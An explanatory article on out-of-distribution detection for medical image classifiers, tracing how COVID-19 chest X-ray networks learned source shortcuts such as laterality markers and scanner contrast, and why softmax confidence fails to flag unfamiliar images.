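# Latent-space out-of-distribution detection in medical imaging: COVID-19 chest X-ray classifiers and unseen image sources

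## What does out-of-distribution detection mean for a medical image?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising when a trained model has received an input unlike the data it learned from. In medical imaging, that model is often a classifier, a program that turns an image into a probability for each of a fixed set of findings. Developers train it on images from a few hospitals, and it then receives images from elsewhere. An image is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same sources and conditions as the training images, and OOD if it differs from them in source, acquisition or content.

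DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained a network on COVID-19-positive chest X-rays from journal figures and websites, and negative ones from a single hospital in the United States. They then tested it on X-rays from the region of Valencia in Spain, and it lost about half its predictive performance. For every image, the network returned fifteen numbers, one for COVID-19 and fourteen for other findings. None of them indicated whether the image came from a new source, so a doctor reading the COVID-19 probability would have had no hint that the network performed worse on the Spanish images.

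### From the X-ray detector to the classifier

Radiographers use "detector" for the plate that records the X-rays, while machine-learning researchers use it for the software that flags OOD images. Below, "detector" alone means the software, and "X-ray detector" means the plate.

Chest X-rays from different hospitals can differ in the direction of the beam and the position of the patient. In a posteroanterior (PA) view the beam enters through the patient's back, and in an anteroposterior (AP) view it enters through the chest. The heart lies towards the front of the body, so in an AP view it is further from the plate and casts a larger shadow. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) includes the view among seven factors that can shift a medical image away from the training data. DeGrave and colleagues noticed that the patient's shoulders tended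 to touch the upper border of the COVID-19-positive images and to sit slightly lower in the negative ones.

Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) report in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that X-ray contrast and sharpness vary with the type and generation of the equipment, its hardware components, the vendor's post-processing and the protocol that the technologist follows. Two systems would produce visibly different images of the same lungs on the same day. Nobody can simply crop out these differences, because disease also appears in an X-ray as contrast and local pattern.

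Some of the differences are unrelated to anatomy. Most chest X-rays carry a laterality marker, a letter burned into the image to show left or right, and its style differs between collections. The images that DeGrave and colleagues took from publications also contained arrows and other annotations. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* lists text annotations and patient positioning among the non-disease cues that models learn. Such a cue is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being evidence of the disease.

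The last steps happen in software. Hospitals store X-rays as DICOM files, which hold the image and information about how to display it. This information includes the window, the range of recorded intensities that the display spreads from black to white. Anything outside that range becomes solid black or solid white. Zhang, Griner and colleagues applied each file's default window, reduced the image to 8 bits (256 shades of grey) and shrank it to 224 by 224 pixels. For COVIDx, a public COVID-19 collection, they only resized the images. DeGrave and colleagues needed window information to display the Spanish COVID-19 images, so they discarded X-rays that lacked it.

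These steps, from the signal at the plate to the grid of numbers that enters the classifier, make up the image pipeline. An image source is a specific combination of hospital, scanner, acquisition protocol and processing. One hospital can therefore have several sources, and a software update can create a new source on the same scanner.

### What the classifier computes

A 224-by-224 image is a grid of 50,176 pixels. The network passes it through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from earlier ones. The second-to-last layer produces a fairly short list of features, called the image's embedding. In DenseNet-121, the network design that DeGrave and colleagues used, the embedding has 1,024 entries. Treating these entries as coordinates makes each image a point in a 1,024-dimensional space, called the latent space. Images with similar features are close together in this space,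 whether the similarity is in the lungs or in the marker beside them.

The final layer turns the embedding into one raw score per class. Where the classes exclude one another, a formula called softmax usually converts the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

With two classes and raw scores of 3 and 0, the first class gets about 95% and the second about 5%. The larger figure is the softmax confidence. Because the probabilities always add up to one, none is left over for "neither of these". (The main network of DeGrave and colleagues scored each finding separately, so its probabilities need not add up to one, but it had no output for unfamiliar images either.)

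High confidence is therefore weak evidence that an image is familiar, and classifiers are sometimes more confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. For *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of medical benchmarks for OOD detection, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to name the instruments in gallbladder surgery. Its average confidence was 79% when it labelled ID images "grasper", but 94% when it gave the same label to images of robotic instruments in operations on pigs.

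An OOD detector scores how unusual an image is and flags the image if the score passes a threshold. A latent-space detector gives an image a higher score the further its embedding lies from those of the training images. Many such detectors are post-hoc, meaning a developer can attach them to a finished network without retraining it.

### Changes in appearance and changes in content

In covariate shift, the images look different but the diagnostic categories stay the same. Suppose a classifier has learned to tell lung opacity from pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) on X-rays of normal contrast. A washed-out X-ray of a patient with lung opacity is an example of covariate shift. In semantic shift, the image shows something absent from training, such as a collapsed lung, for which this classifier has no category. Hong and colleagues describe covariate shift as a change in only $P(X)$, the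 distribution of images, and semantic shift as a change in $P(Y)$, the distribution of labels, as well.

Covariate shift is harder to distinguish from a new class in practice than in theory, because the distinction depends largely on how the labels are worded. If the two labels are "COVID-19" and "not COVID-19", an X-ray showing tuberculosis belongs to the second by definition. It therefore counts as a covariate shift under these labels, even if no training image showed the disease.

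Hong and colleagues point out another problem with the two-way scheme. It groups a chest CT slice from a patient with lung opacity with the washed-out X-ray, because lung opacity is one of the classifier's labels. Yet the classifier may still get the X-ray right, while a CT slice makes no sense as input to an X-ray classifier. They therefore add a third type, contextual shift, for a change of imaging method or body region. They still count a child's X-ray sent to a classifier for adults as covariate shift. Gutbrod and colleagues keep the older two-way scheme, but they treat an image as OOD, whatever its label, if its context differs so much that one can reasonably expect unreliable classification.

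Benchmarks also grade OOD images by difficulty. Near-OOD images closely resemble the training images, and far-OOD images plainly do not. For a COVID-19 classifier, a chest X-ray from the same machine showing a lung disease outside the classifier's categories would be near-OOD, and a knee X-ray would be far-OOD. This grading is not entirely objective. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the main benchmark for everyday photographs, sorts the OOD sets for its smaller collections by content. Content did not give a clear split for ImageNet, a collection with a thousand categories, so the benchmark sorts those OOD sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. Low scores on ImageNet's near-OOD images therefore partly reflect how the sets were sorted.

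### Does a new scanner count?

Researchers disagree about whether a chest X-ray from an unfamiliar scanner is out-of-distribution (OOD) when the patient's diagnosis is among the classifier's categories. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) traces the disagreement to a 2020 detection method, Generalized ODIN, whose evaluation treated every covariate-shifted image as OOD. Yang and colleagues later defined all such images as in-distribution (ID). They argued that the purpose of machine learning is to generalise, so a model should cope with a change in an image's appearance rather than reject the image.

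*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) applied that view in a benchmark that counts covariate-shifted images as in-distribution. Earlier detectors had been nearly perfect on the classic test but did far worse on this one. The paper also reports that a score based only on low-level image statistics beat all earlier methods on a classic benchmark built around handwritten digits. Detectors could evidently succeed on that benchmark using differences in appearance alone, without recognizing what the images showed.

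*OpenOOD v1.5* likewise counts corrupted, restyled and resampled photographs as in-distribution, which lowered most detectors' scores on near-OOD images by more than 10%. Zhang, Yang and colleagues argue that flagging one of these photographs is a mistake, because a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurry dog unknown. Also, a classifier that withholds its answer on every flagged image would discard correct answers.

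Their formal definition of OOD is in tension with their exemption for covariate shift. The definition calls a distribution OOD if nearly all of it lies in regions where the training distribution has practically no mass, and it makes no exception for images with familiar labels. Images from a scanner that leaves a consistent trace in every image could meet this definition. They add the exemption afterwards, as a decision about what detectors ought to do.

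Gutbrod and colleagues want detectors to flag a change of scanner. Medical training data are scarce, and privacy rules restrict access to much of what exists, so a developer may be unable to make a classifier robust to every machine. They argue that detecting unfamiliar images can achieve more in that situation than further attempts at robustness. They keep covariate-shifted images as a separate group, label them "covariate-shifted ID", and test whether detectors can tell them from ordinary ID images. The name is confusing because it includes "ID" even though the detector is supposed to flag these images.

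The blurry-dog argument assumes that the classifier still recognises the dog. A chest X-ray classifier may not still work on unfamiliar images, and whether it does depends on the classifier as much as on the scanner. Zhang, Griner and colleagues tested two COVID-19 models on the same three outside collections. One fell from perfect internal performance to little better than chance, while the other performed about as well as it had on its internal data. The same unfamiliar X-ray therefore deserves a warning with the first model but perhaps not with the second. *ImageNet-OOD* describes an approach that follows this logic, called failure detection, which counts a covariate-shifted image as ID only if the classifier gets it right. But this requires knowing the right answer, which a hospital installing new software does not have. It seems better to flag images from the new scanner until somebody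 has checked that the classifier works on local images, after which the flags become a nuisance.

### How researchers score a detector

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, which some papers report as 50 and 100. The positive cases are patients with the disease when AUROC is used to evaluate a COVID-19 classifier, but usually the OOD images when it is used to evaluate an OOD detector. A detector can therefore have a high AUROC whether the classifier gets all the images right or all of them wrong.

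Take an invented test with 20 ID and 20 OOD images, where the detector's score is a distance from the training images:

| Distance | ID images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 17 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 7 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 12 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 |

There are 400 ways to pair an OOD image with an ID image. Each of the twelve OOD images at distance 8 outranks 19 ID images, which makes 228 correct pairs. Each of the seven at distance 4 outranks 17, which adds 119, and the one at distance 2 outranks none. The AUROC is the fraction of correct pairs, 347/400, or about 0.87.

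AUROC covers every possible threshold, but a working system has to use one. FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts at the threshold that accepts 95% of the ID images, so lower is better. In the example, accepting 19 of the 20 ID images means accepting every distance up to 5, which also lets through eight of the 20 OOD images. The FPR@95 is therefore 40%, a poor result despite the respectable-sounding AUROC of 0.87.

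Some papers use the name FPR@95 for a different quantity. Zhang, Yang and colleagues treat OOD images as the positive class, so their FPR@95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD images. To catch 19 of the 20 OOD images in the table, the detector must flag every image with a distance of 4 or more, which includes three ID images. By this definition, the same detector has an FPR@95 of 15% on the same images.

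The two are easily confused, as Gutbrod and colleagues' paper shows. They too name OOD as the positive class, but they describe FPR@95 as the false positive rate when 95% of the ID data are correctly classified. With OOD as the positive class, that rate would always be 5%, so they seem to mean the share of OOD images accepted. However, their code extends that of OpenOOD, whose paper defines the measure the other way round, so the wording alone doesn't settle which quantity they report. Comparing FPR@95 between two papers is safe only after checking what each held at 95%.

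## What went wrong when COVID-19 classifiers met X-rays from new hospitals?

In 2020, research groups published neural networks that seemed to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays almost perfectly. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) reviewed this work in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* and found that most groups had tested their networks on images from the same collections they had used for training, so the tests could not show whether the networks worked on images from other sources. DeGrave and colleagues had already rebuilt a typical classifier from that period to test on the Spanish X-rays.

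### One collection per diagnosis

They assembled their training images the same way the earlier groups had. Dataset I combined GitHub-COVID, the 408 images from journals and websites, with ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 X-rays from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). None of the NIH X-rays shows COVID-19. In GitHub-COVID, 312 images come from COVID-19 cases, and most of the others show pneumonia with a different cause.

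The team intended Dataset II as a fairer case. Its negative images come from PadChest, a collection from one hospital in Valencia, and its positive ones from BIMCV-COVID-19+, which covers several hospitals in the same region. The same research team published both collections. DeGrave and colleagues list the make-up of all four:

| Collection | Dataset | Images | COVID-19-positive | AP views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
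| ChestX-ray14 | I | 112,120 | 0 | 40.0% |
| GitHub-COVID | I | 408 | 312 | 26.0% |
| PadChest | II | 96,270 | 0 | 4.7% |
| BIMCV-COVID-19+ | II | 1,596 | 1,596 | 58.1% |

The network trained on Dataset I had an AUROC of 0.992 on held-out patients from Dataset I and 0.76 on Dataset II, a pair of image sources from Valencia, Spain. The network trained on Dataset II had an AUROC of 0.995 internally and 0.70 on Dataset I. The team had expected Dataset II to contain fewer shortcuts, but training on it led to the larger drop.

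The paper's statement that the network lost half its predictive performance makes sense only if performance is measured from chance, an AUROC of 0.5. The network's AUROC fell from 0.992 to 0.76, so its margin above chance fell from 0.492 to 0.26, a loss of 47%. The network trained on Dataset II lost 60% of its margin.

Performance can drop on new images for reasons other than shortcuts, and the team checked two of them. Large networks may be more prone to picking up accidental patterns, so the team trained two simpler models and a version of the main network with one output instead of fifteen. The external AUROCs of these variants ranged from 0.49 to 0.74, no better than those of the main network. The labels might also mean different things in different datasets. X-rays printed in journals probably show visible disease, whereas BIMCV-COVID-19+ labels patients as positive based on a laboratory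 test, regardless of how their lungs look. The team therefore retrained the network on Dataset II, counting an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted possible signs of COVID-19. This network scored 0.973 internally and 0.74 on Dataset I, so most of the gap remained.

### Why the source was easier to learn than the disease

In both datasets, an image's source is nearly enough to identify its label. Statisticians call this confounding. Source and label vary together, so we cannot tell from the data which of them matters. DeGrave and colleagues describe the common way of building COVID-19 datasets as close to the worst case of confounding.

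How close is easy to work out. Take a rule that ignores the lungs and gives every GitHub-COVID image a high score and every NIH image a low one. Over the whole of Dataset I, all 312 positive images get the high score. Of the 112,216 negative images, 112,120 get the low score and 96 tie with the positives. If a tie counts as half a correct pair, the AUROC of this rule is

$$1 - \frac{96/2}{112{,}216} \approx 0.9996$$

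The equivalent rule makes no mistakes on Dataset II, so an internal AUROC of 0.992 is not evidence that a network has learned anything about COVID-19.

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on the training images. Learning to tell the two sources apart reduces those errors, and so does learning to recognise the disease. In Dataset II, the source of an image always predicts its label correctly, so training never penalises the network for relying on the source. The disease is also a less reliable cue, because some patients with a positive laboratory test have lungs that look normal even to an excellent radiologist, whereas every image comes from one of the two collections. A network that used only the lungs would probably finish training with more errors than one that had learned to recognise the source.

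More data of the same kind would not help, since another 100,000 NIH X-rays would only add examples of the NIH style. Developers cannot easily train the source out of the network either. A family of methods called unsupervised domain adaptation tries to do this by making the network's features look alike for all sources. DeGrave and colleagues point out that these methods fail when source and diagnosis coincide, because features with no trace of the source would have no trace of the diagnosis either. (A latent-space detector inherits the problem, since it measures distances between those same features.)

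A cue that helps a classifier in training can hurt its performance on other data, as the X-ray view illustrates. In Dataset II, 58% of the positive images are AP views, compared with 5% of the negative ones, so a classifier using only the view would have an AUROC of about 0.77. In Dataset I, AP views are more common among the negative NIH images than in GitHub-COVID. A network that learned to treat an AP view as a sign of COVID-19 would therefore tend to do worse there than one that ignored the view.

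### Which features the network used

DeGrave and colleagues first made saliency maps, which mark how much each pixel influenced the output, because the drop in AUROC alone could not show what the network relied on. Their method, Expected Gradients, gradually blends a reference image into the image under study and adds up how strongly the output responds to each pixel along the way. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where signs of COVID-19 would appear. They also highlighted laterality markers, arrows, image edges, the diaphragm and the heart's outline, none of which radiologists routinely check for COVID-19.

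A saliency map shows which pixels influence a classifier but not what about them matters. To find out, the team used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. One GAN learned to turn negative X-rays into images that pass for positive, and the other learned the reverse. The training also required that an X-ray sent through both come back unchanged. The GANs altered the opacity of the lungs, which is a genuine sign of the disease, but they also added and removed markers and annotations and changed the brightness of the image borders.

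DeGrave and colleagues report that when they gave the altered images to the classifiers, AUROC against the original labels fell from 0.991 to 0.14 for one dataset and from 0.995 to 0.11 for the other. Values this far below 0.5 mean that the classifiers ranked most images by their new class, so the GANs must have changed most of what the classifiers relied on. But the GANs changed lungs and markers together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

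The team edited two X-rays by hand, swapping the laterality markers between a COVID-19-positive image and a negative one. They measured the classifier's output in log odds, where zero means a probability of 50%. For the negative image, the output rose from −13.86 to −0.01, raising the probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to almost 50%. Since the lungs were unchanged, a very confident output may have little to do with them. For the positive image, the output fell from 10.00 to 4.37, lowering the probability from 99.995% to about 98.7%.

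Any change to the image might have affected the output, so the team also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None changed the output for the positive image as much as swapping the marker did, and only about four did for the negative image. Swapping markers that the saliency maps had not highlighted changed the output by less than 0.1.

They tested the position of the shoulders in a similar way, by copying a negative patient's collarbones and shoulders into the top corners of the image. The output rose from −11.24 to −4.77, more than for nearly all of 1,000 random patches moved to the same place. A second X-ray gave a similar result. Both images were still classified as negative, with predicted COVID-19 probabilities of about 1% and 3%. These experiments on a handful of X-rays show that a marker or a shoulder can change the output a lot, but they don't measure how often this decides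 a diagnosis.

Some shortcuts also work in new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise the patient's sex and the X-ray view, and these networks still had AUROCs of about 0.95 or higher on the other dataset. If COVID-19 were more common among men than among women in two hospitals, a classifier could gain accuracy in both by recognising men. The difference in patient positioning was also similar in the two datasets. Part of the external AUROC of 0.76 may therefore rest on shortcuts, and the team concluded that only a minority of the performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. That conclusion is plausible, but they inferred it from these results and did not measure the share directly.

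### Cropping to the lungs

An obvious response is to clean the data, as Ben Ahmed and colleagues did in 2021. Several earlier studies had taken their non-COVID images from children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were over 40 on average. A network could do well on such data by using the size of the rib cage. The team left out the paediatric images and those from journal figures. They compared 655 X-rays of COVID-19 patients with 1,069 of patients who had other kinds of pneumonia before the pandemic. To remove dates, letters and arrows, they used a segmentation network, which outlines organs, to find the lungs, then cropped each image to a rectangle around them.

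The first classifier was trained on German images for COVID-19 and NIH images for pneumonia. It reached an AUROC of 1.00 on held-out images from these two sources and 0.38 on images from other sources. A score of 0.38 is worse than chance, so the features it had learned to associate with COVID-19 were apparently more common in the new pneumonia images than in the new COVID-19 images.

A second classifier, trained on two Valencian datasets, BIMCV-COVID-19+ and PadChest, scored 0.96 on seen sources and 0.63 on unseen ones. Ben Ahmed and colleagues suggest that it may have learned some real signs of disease, though they attribute most of its performance to confounders. It correctly labelled 88% of the COVID-19 images from a hospital in Arkansas, compared with 68% for the first classifier. However, the Arkansas collection contains only COVID-19 patients, so a classifier would also do better there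 if it simply labelled more images as COVID-19.

The team also fine-tuned the German–NIH classifier by continuing its training on 80 COVID-19 images from BIMCV-COVID-19+ and 80 pneumonia images from CheXpert, a collection from the United States. Accuracy on these two sources improved. The team hoped that fine-tuning had steered the network towards the disease, but heat maps of the image regions that influenced its predictions were inconclusive. A simpler explanation is that the network may have learned to tell the two new sources apart, since all the new COVID-19 images came from one and all the new pneumonia images came from the other.

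Ben Ahmed and colleagues could not identify the remaining shortcuts because they had few collections and incomplete records of how the owners had processed the images. They suggest that a hospital may reserve one X-ray machine for its COVID-19 ward, so any trace the machine leaves in its images predicts the disease. They also suggest the patient's position as a possible shortcut, because sicker patients are more likely to be X-rayed lying down.

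### Contrast and sharpness

Cropping an X-ray does not change its contrast or sharpness, and Zhang and colleagues developed a test for these features in 2023. They randomly split 46,894 normal chest X-rays into two halves, changed the contrast of one half, and trained a network to tell the halves apart. Because all the X-rays were normal, the network could succeed only by learning the difference in contrast. They trained a second network on sharpness in the same way and called both networks "shortcut detectives".

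Each network had to pass two tests on COVID-19 data from Henry Ford Health, a US hospital group that had collected data from positive and negative patients at the same hospitals in the same months. The networks were not supposed to be able to separate the two groups using the original images, and their AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.56. After the researchers altered the contrast or sharpness of one group's images, the networks separated the groups perfectly.

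Zhang and colleagues then applied the two networks to COVIDx, a dataset that computer scientists had assembled. Although neither network was trained on COVID-19 cases, the sharpness network separated the COVID-19 images in COVIDx from the others with an AUROC of 0.84, and the contrast network did so with an AUROC of 0.81. On three datasets that medical institutions had curated, the AUROCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

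The study trained one COVID-19 classifier on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford images, and only the Henry Ford classifier performed about as well on outside data as it did internally. The COVIDx classifier's AUROC fell from 1.00 internally to between 0.57 and 0.61 on the three medical collections, while the Henry Ford classifier had 0.78 internally and between 0.75 and 0.79 on outside data. A developer who looked only at the internal results would have chosen the COVIDx classifier, which did worse on outside data. An AUROC of 0.78 may also be closer to the accuracy possible with chest X-rays, since radiologists do not reliably diagnose COVID-19 from an X-ray alone.

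The test shows that the COVIDx classifier could have used either contrast or sharpness, but it doesn't prove that it did. The two training sets also differed in other ways. But one of the three clean collections contained COVID-19 and negative images from the same Valencian hospitals and the same months, and BIMCV-COVID-19+ also contains COVID-19 images from hospitals in that region. The shortcut problem seems to come less from the X-rays themselves than from the practice of taking COVID-19 and negative images from different places.

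### Recognising a collection from the heart and lungs

These studies did not settle how much an X-ray still reveals about its origin after cleaning. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, tested this with "Name That Dataset!", a game computer-vision researchers devised in 2011 in which a network must identify which collection an image came from. They used 100,000 frontal chest X-rays from each of four large collections: ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, PadChest and MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a hospital in Boston. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

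The researchers tried to make it hard to identify which collection an X-ray came from. They saved all images in the same file format with the same compression, resized them to the same dimensions and standardised each image's brightness values. No patient appeared in both the training and the test images. In one version, they cropped the X-rays to the lungs and covered the upper corners, where markers usually sit, with black patches. A standard network, ResNet50, still identified the right collection 99.28% of the time. In another version, they blacked out everything except the heart, the lungs and the large vessels between them, and accuracy was 98.96%. Even when the images showed only thin white outlines of the organs on a black background, the network was right in almost 89% of cases.

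The outlines contain no contrast, grain or sharpness, so some of the differences must be in the size, shape or position of the organs. These may partly reflect differences between the patients. According to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), most patients in the PadChest images it analysed are over 65, while the CheXpert images show clearly more men than women. The segmentation software might also draw slightly different outlines on images from different scanners. The network gained another ten percentage points from seeing the tissue itself, probably in part because of how the images were produced and processed. Dack and Dai had to convert two of the collections from another file format, and converting images to a shared format does not necessarily remove the effects of earlier processing.

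The result means that cropping X-rays to the lungs does not remove the signs of their source, so a diagnostic network can still use those signs to predict disease when source and disease go together in the training data. It does not prove that any particular diagnostic classifier does this. Dack and Dai trained their networks only to identify which collection an image came from, whereas recognising the source improves a diagnostic network's predictions in training only if the source helps predict the label. Learning source differences would have helped the Henry Ford classifier little on its training images, and it worked about equally well at other hospitals.

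### Training with added noise

Many developers cannot collect thousands of matched patients as Henry Ford did. In *Noise Injection*, Mai and Hall (2025) trained on only 245 COVID-19 images from BIMCV-COVID-19+ and 264 pneumonia images from PadChest, which they cropped to the chest area. During training, they added four kinds of random noise to the images. Gaussian noise shifts every pixel by a small random amount, and speckle noise does so in proportion to the pixel's brightness. Poisson noise imitates the random arrival of X-ray photons, and salt-and-pepper noise turns some pixels black or white (5% in this study). Scanners leave different noise in their images, and a network that sees many kinds of noise for both diagnoses should rely less on any one of them.

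The external test used 849 images from four other collections, two with COVID-19 patients and two with pneumonia patients. Averaged over 31 training runs, the results were:

| | Internal, no noise | Internal, noise | External, no noise | External, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.886 | 0.858 | 0.827 | 0.879 |
| Pneumonia images recognised | 77.0% | 80.3% | 67.3% | 77.5% |
| COVID-19 images recognised | 77.8% | 72.5% | 82.5% | 83.7% |

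Mai and Hall report the last two rows as recall and specificity. Their class numbering makes pneumonia the positive class, and the reported accuracies and F1 scores are consistent only with that reading. Recall here is therefore the share of pneumonia images that the classifier identifies, whereas in most COVID-19 studies it is the share of COVID-19 patients. So the external gain came almost entirely from pneumonia images that the classifier had previously mistaken for COVID-19. Its ability to find COVID-19 at new hospitals hardly changed, and on the internal test it fell by about five percentage points, which is only two of the 38 COVID-19 images per run.

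Mai and Hall emphasise that the difference between internal and external AUROC shrank from 0.060 to 0.021 with noise. This is partly because the internal score fell, and the classifier then scored higher on external images than on internal ones. The rise in external AUROC from 0.827 to 0.879 is more useful to a hospital that wants to use such a classifier. Even without noise, the classifier did far better than the 0.63 that Ben Ahmed and colleagues got in 2021 after training on images from the same two collections. Mai and Hall used a different segmentation network and newer starting weights, so choices like these may matter as much as the noise.

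The method depended on the training collections being similar. Mai and Hall repeated the experiment with three pairs of collections from unrelated hospital networks, such as German COVID-19 images with NIH pneumonia images. Noise again improved external performance, but the gap between internal and external results was still large. They suspect the classifiers kept using shortcuts when the two sources differed enough.

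The same doubt applies to the main experiment, because no collection in its external test supplied both COVID-19 and pneumonia images. If a shortcut also happened to separate these collections, it would raise the external AUROC. A stricter test would use positive and negative patients from the same hospitals and months, like those in the medical collections that Zhang and colleagues used.

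## Why is a classifier confident about an image unlike its training data?

A classifier that relies on shortcuts will make mistakes at a new hospital. Its confidence does not reliably fall on unfamiliar images, partly because of how classifiers calculate it. Doctors therefore cannot avoid these mistakes just by disregarding low-confidence answers, which is why a separate detector is useful.

### Sharing probability among the known classes

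Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the term for class $i$ gives that class's probability in terms of the raw scores, or logits, now written $s_1, \dots, s_K$:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq i} e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of −7 and −10 give the first class the same 95% as logits of 3 and 0, even if such low values mean that the network detected little sign of either class. Because the classifier has no option for "none of these", softmax confidence estimates how well the best class fits compared with the rest, assuming that one of them is right.

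Take an invented classifier with two features, $z_1$ and $z_2$. The training images of class A have an average embedding of (2, 0), and those of class B have an average of (−2, 0). The logits are $z_1$ for A and $-z_1$ for B. The second feature averages zero in both classes, so it does not help to tell them apart and the classifier ignores it. The probability of class A is then $1/(1 + e^{-2z_1})$:

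| Embedding | Logits (A, B) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), the average of class A | 2, −2 | 0.982 |
| (2, 2) | 2, −2 | 0.982 |
| (4, 0) | 4, −4 | 0.9997 |
| (0, 0), halfway between the classes | 0, 0 | 0.5 |

The second image might be an X-ray with an unfamiliar grain. It differs from a typical class A image only in the feature that the classifier ignores, so the classifier is equally confident about both. The third image is as far from the class A average as the second, but it is further from class B, and the classifier is more confident about it than about a typical training image. Confidence is low only near the boundary between the classes.

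Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) describe the same limitation more generally in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*. At a threshold that accepts 95% of the training images, softmax confidence flags an unfamiliar image only if its embedding is closer to a decision boundary than roughly 95% of the training embeddings are. A score based on where the training embeddings lie, such as a distance from them, can flag the image if its embedding falls anywhere outside their clusters.

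### Scoring each finding separately

Many chest X-ray classifiers do not use softmax, because a patient can have several findings at once. Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2022), in *A knee cannot have lung disease*, studied CheXnet, a widely used network for the 14 findings in ChestX-ray14. It passes each logit through its own sigmoid function:

$$\sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

A classifier can give 14 outputs close to zero, but this doesn't show that the image is unlike its training data, because a healthy chest should also give 14 low outputs. A hospital that treated low outputs as a warning would flag its healthy patients. Wollek and colleagues report that 46% of the images in ChestX-ray14 have the label "no finding".

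A sigmoid also does nothing to keep the output low for an unfamiliar image. Wang, Bocchieri and colleagues (2021) note in *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?* that a sigmoid output is the same as a softmax over two logits, one of which is fixed at zero. Each output therefore compares the presence of a finding with its absence, with no option for an image that isn't a chest X-ray. In the two-feature example, a sigmoid with the logit $2z_1$ gives the same probabilities for class A as the softmax.

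Wang and colleagues tested networks of this kind on three collections of everyday photographs, using photographs without any of the known objects as OOD images. The highest logit separated ID from OOD photographs with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.89. The threshold that accepted 95% of the ID photographs also accepted between 44% and 56% of the OOD ones. The highest sigmoid output would rank the images the same way, because a larger logit always gives a larger sigmoid output.

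Adding up evidence from all the labels reduced this to between 33% and 49%, since a familiar photograph often contains several known objects. The method suits chest X-rays less well because a healthy chest has no findings to add up, whereas every in-distribution photograph in that work contains, by definition, at least one known object.

### Far from the training data

One well-known explanation for high confidence is a theorem from *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018). A ReLU is a step inside a network that replaces negative numbers with zero. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

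Multiplying an input $x$ by an ever larger number $\alpha$ moves it outwards along a straight line. Because there are only finitely many regions, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. In that region the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. The gap between the largest logit and the others therefore grows linearly with $\alpha$, and the softmax confidence approaches 100%.

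The theorem requires that no two classes have the same $v_k$ in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a trained network. Its conclusion holds for almost every direction. The two-feature classifier illustrates the exceptions if we treat its features as the input. Along the line $z_1 = 0$, the logits stay equal and the confidence stays at 50%, but in every other direction the confidence rises towards 100%.

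The theorem by Hein and colleagues also requires an input that can grow without limit. They state that it does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. They still tested the idea on networks for small pictures by multiplying random noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor ranged from 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits to 28 for one trained on house numbers. After they forced the pixels back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still had a confidence above 95%. A network can therefore be highly confident about noise even when the pixel values are valid, but at a factor of 28 about 96% of the pixels would be solid white.

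An X-ray from another hospital has the same range of pixel values as the training images and shows lungs and ribs in roughly the usual places. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, developed a method that guarantees low confidence far from the training data, but the guarantee would help little with an X-ray close to that data.

Pearce and colleagues estimated how much this extrapolation matters in practice. They trained networks on five standard collections of small images and used the other collections as OOD images. Softmax-based scores had an average AUROC of 0.884, well above the 0.5 expected by chance. They attribute this to a filtering effect. A network learns to respond to features that distinguish its classes, and an image of something else tends to produce weaker responses or unusual combinations of them, both of which tend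 to lower confidence.

A score based on the density of the training embeddings raised the AUROC by 0.042, to 0.926. Pearce and colleagues attribute this gain to OOD images that lay away from the training clusters but still received high softmax confidence. They attribute the remaining shortfall of 0.074 from a perfect score to overlap, where familiar and unfamiliar images have practically the same embedding. No detector that uses only those embeddings can tell such images apart. However, their analysis would also count any error from a poorly fitted density model as overlap.

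### Close to the training data

The filtering effect probably protects less against a change of hospital, because a chest X-ray from another hospital contains most of what the network learned to respond to, including any shortcuts. Suppose $z_1$ in the two-feature example measures the style of the laterality marker instead of the state of the lungs. An X-ray of healthy lungs with the wrong style of marker would then land at (2, 0), and the classifier would assign it to the disease class with 0.982 confidence. The marker swap by DeGrave and colleagues shows that a real classifier can respond this way.

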